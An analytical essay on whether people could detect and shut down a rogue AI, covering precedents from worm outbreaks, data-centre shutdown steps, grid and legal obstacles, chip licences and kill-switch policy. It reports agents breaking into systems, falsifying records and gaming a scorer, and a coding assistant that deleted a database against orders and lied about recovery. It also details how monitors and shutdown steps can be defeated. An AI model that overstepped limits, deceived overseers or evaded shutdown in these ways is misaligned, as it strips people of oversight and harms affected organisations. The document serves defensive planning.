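The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was an accident. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed about 8.5 million others.

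The corrected version couldn't reach many of these computers because they no longer started properly. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand, which took days. As with the Viking lander, the fault had disabled the means of correcting it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, even if the company had reacted no faster.

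### Where people gained time

| Case | How fast it moved | When people or safeguards acted | What limited the harm | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Operators blocked its traffic within an hour | Earlier patches, clogged networks | At least 75,000 machines to repair |
| Conficker | Out of control overnight | Organised response after about ten weeks | Daily blocking of web addresses | Nearly a million infected machines after six years |
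| Flash Crash | Minutes | Automatic pause, with no human decision | Five seconds without trades | An inquiry lasting almost five months |
| WannaCry | Over 200,000 machines in a day | At least 5.5 hours | A flaw in the worm, earlier patches | Over half a million infected machines after 18 months |
| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | Company withdrew the update after 78 minutes | Withdrawal of the update | Days of repair by hand |

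People didn't succeed in any of these cases by reacting faster than the machines. Hutchins came closest, and he needed a flaw in the worm. In the other cases, people relied on safeguards they had already put in place, or limited the later damage through long and incomplete repairs. In terms of the timing test, people who set up an automatic pause have made their decision before the emergency starts, and a patched machine needs no decision at all.

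These cases may make advance safeguards look weaker than they are, because investigators write long reports about worms that spread and seldom about those that patches and automatic filters stopped on the first day. But all three worms exploited flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, so people may not use a safeguard even when it exists.

### How far a worm resembles a rogue AI

Worms are easier opponents than a capable AI, partly because they couldn't change their own methods. Slammer and WannaCry kept doing what their creators had programmed them to do. Conficker improved only when its creator released a new version, so defenders had days or weeks between changes. An AI that could read about the response and rewrite its own tools might adapt within hours. It might also use flaws that nobody had patched. Even when a patch exists, attackers may soon get exploits faster. *Autonomous AI Hacking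 and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes researchers using AI to reproduce hundreds of known flaws quickly from public information.

In other respects, the comparison with worms overstates an AI attacker's strength. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, and one infected machine sent out as many as 26,000 copies a second. A 100-gigabyte model is more than 250 million times as large. Sending one copy of it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, which was fast for a server in Slammer's day, would take over two hours. The copy would then need a computer with powerful chips, while Slammer ran on any machine with the flaw it exploited.

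In Palisade Research's replication tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to produce another. That pace is much closer to that of Code Red, a 2001 worm whose population doubled about every 37 minutes, than to Slammer's. Even if every attempt succeeded, the AI would need 8 to 16 hours to double 16 times. A response within an hour was useless against Slammer but could stop such an AI while it had only a few copies. However, people would have to notice the AI that early, and much smaller models could spread faster and run on more machines.

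An AI also wouldn't have to copy itself to benefit from a worm's speed. It could stay on a few powerful computers and release a small program that spread like Slammer, then use the infected machines to steal passwords or hide its traffic. Defenders could cut the AI off from those machines, as they did with Conficker's author, but it could write a new program while they cleaned up the old one. Comparing only the size of an AI's files with a worm's therefore underestimates what the AI could do with ordinary hardware.

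Security experts disagree about how much AI speeds up attacks. Schneier on Security warns that AI agents can now operate "at machine speed and global scale". Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, replies that worms did this decades ago and that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. He says the WannaCry worm could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. He also points to a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network in only three of ten attempts, though stronger models have appeared since.

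Both can be right, because they describe different parts of an attack. Simple programs already automate the search for a way in. The later work, such as exploring a company's network and gaining greater privileges, has mostly needed people. An AI agent could do that work in many companies at once without being especially fast in any of them. The main change would then be the number of attacks defenders had to handle at once.

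Hutchins recommends limiting in advance what an intruder can reach with one stolen password, since a company that needs half an hour to remove an intruder gains little from an instant alarm. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his recommendations but objects that Hutchins trusts a security vendor's figures for how fast human attackers move while rejecting the same vendor's figures on AI. That objection affects estimates of how long defenders have more than it affects the choice of defence, because limiting what a stolen password can reach works however fast the attacker moves.

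## Whether power, networks and chips could be cut

An AI stops running when its computer shuts down, whatever its goals. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Michael Vermeer of RAND calls a local off switch "probably technically trivial", because it can be as simple as unplugging a cable. He calls a worldwide switch almost impossible. The easiest case to analyse is a system running on a few machines that people have already found.

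### Six steps from an alarm to the power line

A team led by the political scientist Jeff Colgan, of Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, studied this case for the United States. Their paper, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six responses, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
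| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, nobody can reach it, or the AI has compromised it |
| 5. Force companies to cut its network connections | Network and data centre companies | Officials have to reach many companies, may miss a connection, and have untested or unsuitable legal powers |
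| 6. Cut the building off from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The early steps depend on AI companies, which have begun to improve them. Axios reports that at OpenAI, one AI now reads the reasoning of others and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, staff took 5.5 hours to begin stopping the agents. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff could still wrongly dismiss an alarm, as they did with the one on 27 June.

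Monitoring can also miss an attack altogether. Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitor on them ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time but missed another 20 in all ten runs.

For the second step, the software company MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can stop a single request or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. Presumably it can't block a password that the agent has stolen from somebody else. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already obtained and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

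Officials would need to cut the grid connection only if the earlier steps had failed. The developer might refuse to act or be unable to, the AI might have turned the developer's systems against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable AI could cause any of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people involved. If each of the first five steps had an independent 20% chance of failing, all five would fail only about once in 3,000 cases. If an AI were trying to defeat them all, they could fail together far more often, because one set of false records might defeat several steps at once.

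### A rogue agent in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, whose weights aren't public, and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on rented machines in a colocation data centre, a building whose owner rents space to many customers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down.

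Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials through the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. It then starts extracting payments it calls consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders can. The firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent supplies it with false logs.

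The first three steps have failed by this point, but the building's operator could still switch off the rented machines. Cutting power to the whole building would be worse because it would also affect every other customer. Officials would need to cut the power only if the operator refused or couldn't act, and this would work only if the agent couldn't move elsewhere.

This is a narrow combination, because an agent that can defeat the firm, the developer and the operator might well have prepared another place to run. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere before people can detect it and order one. However, the agent would need a copy of its own weights and chips that can run a leading model. Access to a hospital's network would not necessarily give it those chips. An agent could therefore do a lot of damage through hundreds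 of organisations while still depending on the chips in one building.

### No quick legal route

If the companies involved didn't act, officials would have to force a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown and call the grid "at best a weak backstop".

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer, or for an emergency in which a program in one building endangers people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually obtain a court order, but the program could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

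Grid operators have emergency procedures, but these are for electricity shortages, not for switching off a customer that runs a dangerous AI. In January 2026, PJM (2026), which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., told its members that it had requested a federal order under the Federal Power Act. The order was meant to keep the region supplied during a severe shortage by directing some large customers, including data centres, to run their backup generators.

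The legal obstacle is greatest in a moderately serious emergency. If an AI threatened civilisation, officials might quickly ignore the law, as Colgan and colleagues acknowledge. They would be more reluctant to ignore it to stop an agent that was collecting fraudulent consulting fees, even though the agent might be much easier to stop at that stage.

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes, some of which are legal and institutional uncertainties. Another is the difficulty of finding the agent. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the agent could be in one of many smaller and less visible data centres. Even if officials found the right building and obtained an order, the building's backup power might keep the agent running.

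### When the grid connection fails

Data centres have backup power because their customers expect them to keep working when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this equipment worked. According to Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), PJM's region has had at least three large events of this kind, on 10 July 2024, 17 February 2025 and 22 July 2026.

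In the February event, a high-voltage line malfunctioned and about 40 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power together. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes (Blunt and Hiller, 2026, *A New Threat to Power Grids*). In July 2026, a fault on one line in northern Virginia led data centres using about 3,800 megawatts to disconnect from the grid, the largest such event PJM has experienced. Power Magazine calls this a success for the data centres, since the equipment did exactly what its owners had set it to do.

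Nobody was trying to stop an AI in these events, but an official who cut the grid connection would probably trigger the same equipment. Backup generators can run for a long time. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that a small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators for 24 hours in July 2026 after losing its gas turbines. That is much longer than the 30 to 60 minutes an agent needed to set up a working copy on another machine in Palisade Research's tests.

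People who can get into the building can switch off the generators too, but they can probably also switch off the servers directly. Cutting the grid connection is useful mainly to support the people on site, or to make the generators use up their fuel while officials block further deliveries.

Some new data centres won't depend on the grid. Axios cites a count of 12 planned projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. That is almost three times the load that left the grid in July, although companies often announce projects long before they finish them. A site with its own gas turbines still needs gas, so closing the pipeline might shut it down even if cutting its grid connection wouldn't. Officials would need a different plan for each kind of site.

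Officials would also have to avoid damaging the grid. Electricity supply has to match demand closely, so suddenly losing many large customers can push voltage and frequency out of their normal range. Utility Dive reports that demand across PJM's region fell by about 3.8% in the July event, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, and that voltage and frequency swung widely. The grid kept working, which suggests that officials could disconnect one data centre, or even dozens, without causing a blackout. They would probably have to disconnect a whole country's data centres in stages, and an AI could use the delay to move to sites that still had power.

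PJM is considering rules that would require data centres to stay connected during brief faults. This would protect the grid, but it wouldn't make an AI easier to stop, because the data centres would still have backup generators.

### Chips that need permission to run

AI chips could be designed so that people can disable them without cutting off the electricity. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with a valid "operating licence", similar to the permits Gruetzemacher suggests for robots.

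In one possible design, an authority signs each licence with a secret cryptographic key. The chip checks the signature and the expiry date, and stops when the licence runs out. A thief who copied the model's weights to another licensed chip would gain some time, but the authority could refuse to renew that chip's licence too. As with the robots, the check would have to be built into the hardware.

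Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described a faster version to Hall. Each data centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute, and would stop if the message didn't arrive. This is safer than letting chips run until they receive an order to stop, because an AI could block that order by cutting a chip's network connection. Under Nitzberg's scheme, cutting the connection would stop the chip.

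The drawback is that a fault in the licensing service could stop everyone's chips. If the service failed for six hours, chips that need a message every minute would all stop for almost that long, including any that hospitals rely on. If licences lasted 30 days and their renewal dates were evenly spread, fewer than 1% would expire during the failure. But a rogue AI could then keep using a chip for up to 30 days after people decided to stop it. The best interval depends on how much time people expect to have in an emergency and how reliable they can make the service.

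Licences would also let the authority act without knowing exactly where an AI was running. It could let them all expire, then restore service to data centres one at a time after inspecting each. This would be extremely costly, but inspectors could check known sites instead of searching the whole world. It wouldn't work if enough chips had no lock.

Existing chips are a serious problem because a rule for new chips wouldn't add locks to those that companies had already installed. Suppose that the world's supply of AI compute doubles every year, every new chip has a lock and no old chip wears out. Unlocked chips would make up half of the supply after one year, an eighth after three and about 3% after five, but there would be as many of them as at the start. If there were a million unlocked chips, an AI that needed a thousand would hardly be affected by whether they made up half of the supply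 or 3%. Locks on data centre chips also wouldn't affect small models running on televisions and other household devices.

A government that issued the licences could threaten to switch off another country's hospitals or a political opponent's business. An attacker who stole the secret key could keep a rogue AI's chips running, and one who disabled the licensing service could stop the computers people needed to fight back. Requiring several keyholders to agree would make abuse less likely but would also slow an emergency shutdown. A country that didn't trust the keyholders would have good reason to make or buy chips without locks.

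CNAS recognises part of this problem. It says countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips. It also says similar technology already exists, but engineers would have to strengthen it against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. In September 2026, Axios still described the licence as a proposal, so it couldn't help with an emergency that happened soon.

### Nuclear explosions in space

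None of these measures would be enough to stop an AI whose copies had spread around the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States might do if such an AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three options that could have global reach and that the country might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

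The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and electronic devices below. The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long and could permanently damage the electronics connected to it. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field and the resulting voltage about tenfold. Large data centres may offer good protection.

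The strongest effects also cover a fairly small area. A weapon that exploded less than 100 kilometres up could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75% of its maximum over only about 100,000 of them. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so it would take about 80 explosions to cover it at that strength. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions and, by the same arithmetic, covering all of it would take about 1,500. After each explosion, the atmosphere would need an unknown length of time to recover before it could produce another strong pulse.

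Nobody can know how much this would damage an AI without trying it. It would probably damage the electricity grid more, because long cables pick up more of the pulse. People might then lose the power and communications they needed to fight the AI, while the AI carried on with shielded robots or restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

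Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. If people knew which data centres to target, cutting the power would be better. If they didn't know, they would have to target huge areas and hope to harm the AI more than themselves. It is hard to imagine a realistic case in which this would be the best choice.

### Shutting down the internet

The second option is to leave the AI's computers running but try to stop its copies from spreading and communicating. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately managed networks, which exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and it has no single central switch. Vermeer discusses attacks on three parts of this system.

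If the largest networks, which carry traffic between the others, all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and no published list of them exists. Automatic safeguards might also reverse such an unusual change, and a capable AI could look for routes through smaller networks.

The domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root name servers at the top of the system. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all American allies. However, each root server has many copies, almost 2,000 in total around the world, and other computers store the answers they receive. If the root servers were shut down, most name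 lookups would keep working for about a day, until those stored answers expired.

Even if an attack disabled the internet's name system, an AI could keep a list of numerical addresses and connect to them directly. Very few people could do this, so such an attack might do more to stop people from organising a response than to stop the AI.

People could also disconnect internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling all of them is probably not feasible, but a small number carry a large share of the traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. An AI might still use satellites, private cables and connections within each country. But the files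 containing a model's weights can be very large, so slower connections could at least delay the AI's spread.

A shutdown would at best stop the AI from spreading, because its existing copies would still be running. People would have to find and delete them without using the internet, while much of the infrastructure they depended on was failing, including payments and public safety services. If the internet came back before they finished, the remaining copies could start spreading again. A limited shutdown might still be worthwhile if people had another way to remove the copies and only needed more time.

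### AI that hunts AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI that could follow the rogue AI from machine to machine. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Either type would have to break into computers and survive attacks by the rogue AI. Digital vermin would also slow down the legitimate programs on every machine they reached. People would want a way to turn them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first, as Marcus Hutchins did when he unknowingly triggered WannaCry's kill switch.

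A more fundamental problem is that a hunter/killer AI might need as much freedom to act as the quickly adapting rogue AI it was trying to beat, and people could then lose control of it too. If they restricted it enough to be sure of controlling it, it might lose. Vermeer isn't sure that a hunter/killer AI could be both effective and controllable.

An AI used against the rogue AI would have one important advantage: its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather compute from many poorly connected machines. That advantage would be larger if people acted early, and it would disappear if the rogue AI already controlled large data centres.

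Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the others, though still highly speculative. He suggests combining the options, for example by using AI to remove copies and then restricting the internet to stop any that remain from spreading. The order would matter, because an AI that needed the internet to reach the copies would be of little use after a shutdown.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. His conclusion is persuasive for one country acting alone at short notice. It is weaker evidence about what many governments could achieve with a plan they had already agreed on, because his criteria exclude that kind of response. He recommends such planning, along with more effort to prevent the emergency.

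### The kill-switch debate of September 2026

Politicians had started calling for an AI kill switch before September. In April, when an interviewer asked President Trump if AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, he replied that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

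Reports differ on what the bill would do. According to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026), it would let the government trigger an emergency shutdown. Hall says it would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Such a requirement could have helped in the Brown case, where the developer had licensed its model without keeping any way to stop it. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

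That month, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the risk of human extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then told the BBC that kill switches might have to become mandatory, according to RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026).

Britain had just rejected a version of the idea. The campaign group ControlAI had worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment would let a minister order data centres in the country to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

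On 11 September, the government said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they were still available or under development elsewhere (summarised in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo found the decision understandable. He similarly thought that a single country's switch wouldn't be feasible without the cooperation of AI providers and the whole infrastructure (Monitor, 2026, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*).

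A British switch could stop an AI in a British data centre, which no other country's government could easily do. The government was right that it couldn't stop an AI in Virginia. But if every government refused to create a switch because the AI might be elsewhere, the country where it was running wouldn't have one. National powers would be more useful together than alone, provided that governments could use them at the same time.

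In October, the British government proposed a clause that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Inspections might reveal a dangerous system earlier, but they wouldn't switch it off.

Most of the experts journalists interviewed that month objected to the idea of a single switch but accepted that people could stop particular systems. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, wrote on LinkedIn that an emergency shutdown was possible in theory and practice for a centralised system under its operator's full control. He thought it would be much harder once AI programs had permission to act on other software and machines. Nicolas Papernot, of the University of Toronto, gave the example of an AI that released a worm. Even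 after stopping the AI, people would have to stop every copy of the worm at once, on each device.

Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to think of a kill switch as a collection of measures for stopping, isolating or safely limiting a system. He told Hall that these measures would work only if companies had decided in advance how to respond. Colgan and colleagues say that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

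### Obstacles that preparation could remove

Some of the delays in the Brown case come from rules and contracts, which people can change without new technology. Legislators could create a narrow emergency power to shut down a particular data centre, with a court reviewing the decision afterwards. A shutdown order could cover backup generators as well as the grid connection. Developers could keep a way to stop any powerful model they license, and operators could record which customers are using which machines.

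The possible savings are large. The table uses invented figures for the time from the decision to the moment the machines stop.

| Stage | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a legal order | 3 days | 2 hours |
| Cut the grid connection | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Stop the backup power | 24 hours, when the fuel runs out | No extra time, because staff switch it off as they cut the grid connection |
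| Total | About 4 days | 3 hours |

If an agent needed two days to set itself up elsewhere, preparation would determine whether people stopped it in time. If it needed only one hour, people would be too late even if they had prepared, and would have to rely on automatic systems to isolate the agent before it could copy itself. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends restricting in advance what an AI could attack.

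Regular exercises could expose other delays. An operator might discover that its emergency contact had left the company, or that cutting one customer's power also disabled the building's door locks. Exercises on real equipment would have to be small, since nobody would agree to shut down a working hospital system for a test. But operators could learn a good deal by practising on one row of servers.

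Preparation would help less against copies in countries that refused to cooperate. Agreements could reduce the number of such countries, and chip licences might eventually give people some influence over hardware there. But a government that valued an AI, or suspected that a shutdown request was a rival's trick, could protect the machines running it. Attacking those machines might start a war, so planning by other countries could not guarantee a peaceful shutdown.

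Some technical limits would also remain. People can't safely test a nuclear electromagnetic pulse over a city full of computers, and they can't make the internet useless to an AI while keeping it useful to everyone else. They also can't be certain they have found every copy of the AI on other people's devices. Better records would help find copies in data centres, but not on a household device whose owner has forgotten it is online.

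Practising without AI could make a shutdown less disruptive, but Papernot expects cutting off compute to become harder as more institutions rely on AI. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, considers this growing dependence a more concrete danger than an AI with a will of its own. Companies also have little reason to prepare for a shutdown that would cost them money and help their competitors. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use" a switch, even where one would be trivial to build.

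## Whether people would recognise the danger and agree to act

Even with a working off switch, someone has to realise that an AI is causing the emergency and persuade others to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI's staff struggled with this in June and July 2026, even though they owned the machines and had most of the facts. Governments have never had to do it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four role-plays that RAND ran to find out what senior American officials would want to know and do.

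### An attack with no known attacker

RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. RAND designed the exercise for 10 to 16 players, who acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

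In the first turn, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computers around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

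In every run, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | What it meant for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt further moves, for example around Taiwan | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should join |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads | Rapid, close cooperation |

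The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China to help shut down networks. Choosing the wrong response would therefore waste time and could also alienate the country whose help mattered most.

Officials might sensibly decide to wait for better evidence, but this would help a rogue AI more than any other attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see a 60% chance that China is responsible for an attack, a 30% chance that a rogue AI is, and a 10% chance that terrorists are. An immediate response works only if it targets the right attacker, so acting against China now succeeds 60% of the time. If they wait a week, they will know who is responsible, and the right response will still work 90% of the time against China or terrorists, but only 10% of the time against an AI, because it will have spread. On these numbers, waiting is still the better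 choice, since it succeeds 66% of the time overall and avoids a 40% risk of confronting China by mistake.

To get around this, the players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating data centres is probably the most useful of these against a rogue AI, because officials could start before they had identified it.

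### What the players found missing

The players wanted to shut down only the most vulnerable systems, but they didn't know which those were. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which doesn't show which systems to shut down first. They also doubted that the government could coordinate a shutdown with all the companies that make and run such systems, some of them abroad, and they had no estimate of the harm a shutdown would do.

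The players also had trouble understanding the AI. Most people with the necessary expertise work for private companies, and the government would need the owners of affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. Players in one run pointed out that the AI might also have compromised the telephones and internet connections they would use to organise a response. In all four runs, players wanted a private channel, set up before any emergency, for discussing a rogue AI with Chinese officials.

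The players disagreed about whether the public should help by destroying dangerous machines, because some feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In every run, at least some players also wanted plans for developing AI quickly to defend against AI attacks. An emergency caused by AI could therefore lead a government to speed up AI development.

Many players in RAND's exercise thought that by the second turn an effective response might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about a real rogue AI, because RAND wrote the scenario and decided how far the agents had spread. The exercise also can't show how quickly officials would decide, or whether they would order a shutdown that hurt millions of people, because nobody's career or family was at risk and only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere,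 and one run included only one official.

The scenario also made the players' task easier, because they learned after a week who had attacked them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began. OpenAI had the records to work this out and was willing to publish the answer. A country investigating another country's AI might have neither advantage.

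The exercise is more useful for finding gaps, since groups with very different experience kept asking for the same capabilities. Smith and colleagues plan to run it again and may give players some of these, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. That would be a better test because it could show whether having the capabilities changes players' decisions.

Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, found a similar gap outside the game: governments and AI developers don't agree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on which signs would give the best warning. They recommend that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect a loss of control. They also recommend that companies practise their emergency procedures regularly, and that governments protect whistleblowers and consider making companies report incidents.

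### Seven warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a list of warning signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts first list what they would expect to see before an attack. They call the items on this list indicators, and evidence that one of them is happening is called an indication.

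| Indicator | What people might notice |
|---|---|
| Scheming | The AI behaves well in tests but differently in use, or invents reasons for what it did |
| Manipulation | It targets easily influenced people, or talks operators or other AIs into giving it access |
| Deception | It gives false information or leaves out something important |
| Self-preservation | It hides mistakes, resists shutdown or returns to old behaviour after a safety update |
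| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It makes unexpected network connections, asks for unusual permissions or copies data out |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It succeeds in training but pursues a different goal in new situations |
| Drift | It gradually becomes less truthful or follows safety rules less closely |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, after being told repeatedly not to change anything. It created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They treat this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. That may attribute too much planning to the assistant, but its false claim delayed the recovery, whatever the cause.

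They also propose a scale of warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen any of the signs. At level 1, the signs appear only in research, and at level 2 they appear in occasional incidents in real use. At level 3, there are repeated incidents or two signs in the same system. At level 4, there are widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says people can still reverse the situation at level 3 but may begin to lose that ability at level 4.

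The July incident shows how hard it would be to use this scale in an emergency. It happened during a test, which suggests level 1. But the agents gained access they weren't supposed to have, falsified some records of their actions and pursued a high score in a way nobody intended. Those could count as three indicators in one case, and the agents also harmed a real company, which suggests level 4. Yet people stopped them without enormous cost. The scale combines how often something happens, how bad it is and whether people can reverse it, and these don't always point to the same level. Officials who already disagreed about the danger could easily disagree about the level too.

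Some of the signs are also very common. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from AI assistants as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, and cite an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-generated files. Insecure code is a real problem, but human programmers write it too, and an alarm that it could trigger would go off almost all the time.

Even a much more accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous agents were rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 109 alarms, and about 100 of them are false. Staff who investigate these alarms will learn that most are false. OpenAI's responders may have been thinking this way when they dismissed the alarm of 27 June.

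The developer and the company using the model would usually see the signs first, and they could pause an agent within minutes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also want policymakers to be able to use the levels to decide when to step in, without having to understand the technical details. But policymakers can do this only if companies share what they see, and no one is obliged to act when a level is reached. The think tank has left response measures to later papers.

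The framework works best if people lose control gradually, which is the kind of danger the paper anticipates. The paper concedes that AI at the highest levels may act too fast for people to contain it, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that the danger may take a form nobody has listed.

### Whether a failed attack would rouse people

A failed attack might convince people of the danger even if a list of warning signs did not. Some of the arguments against a single decisive strike suggest that an impatient or badly prepared AI might attack too soon. If people survived such an attack, they could study what happened, and politicians would find it harder to dismiss the danger from stronger systems as science fiction.

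Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give several reasons for doubt on their website, *If Anyone Builds It*. One is that people learn much less from an accident if they don't understand the machine. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in their spacecraft in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. But when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

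This contrast is broadly fair but a little too strong. The investigators of the July incident worked out from the agents' records that the agents were trying to fool a scorer. A company that knows this can change the test and watch for the same motive elsewhere. But the finding doesn't explain how training produced the motive, so the company can't be confident of having removed it.

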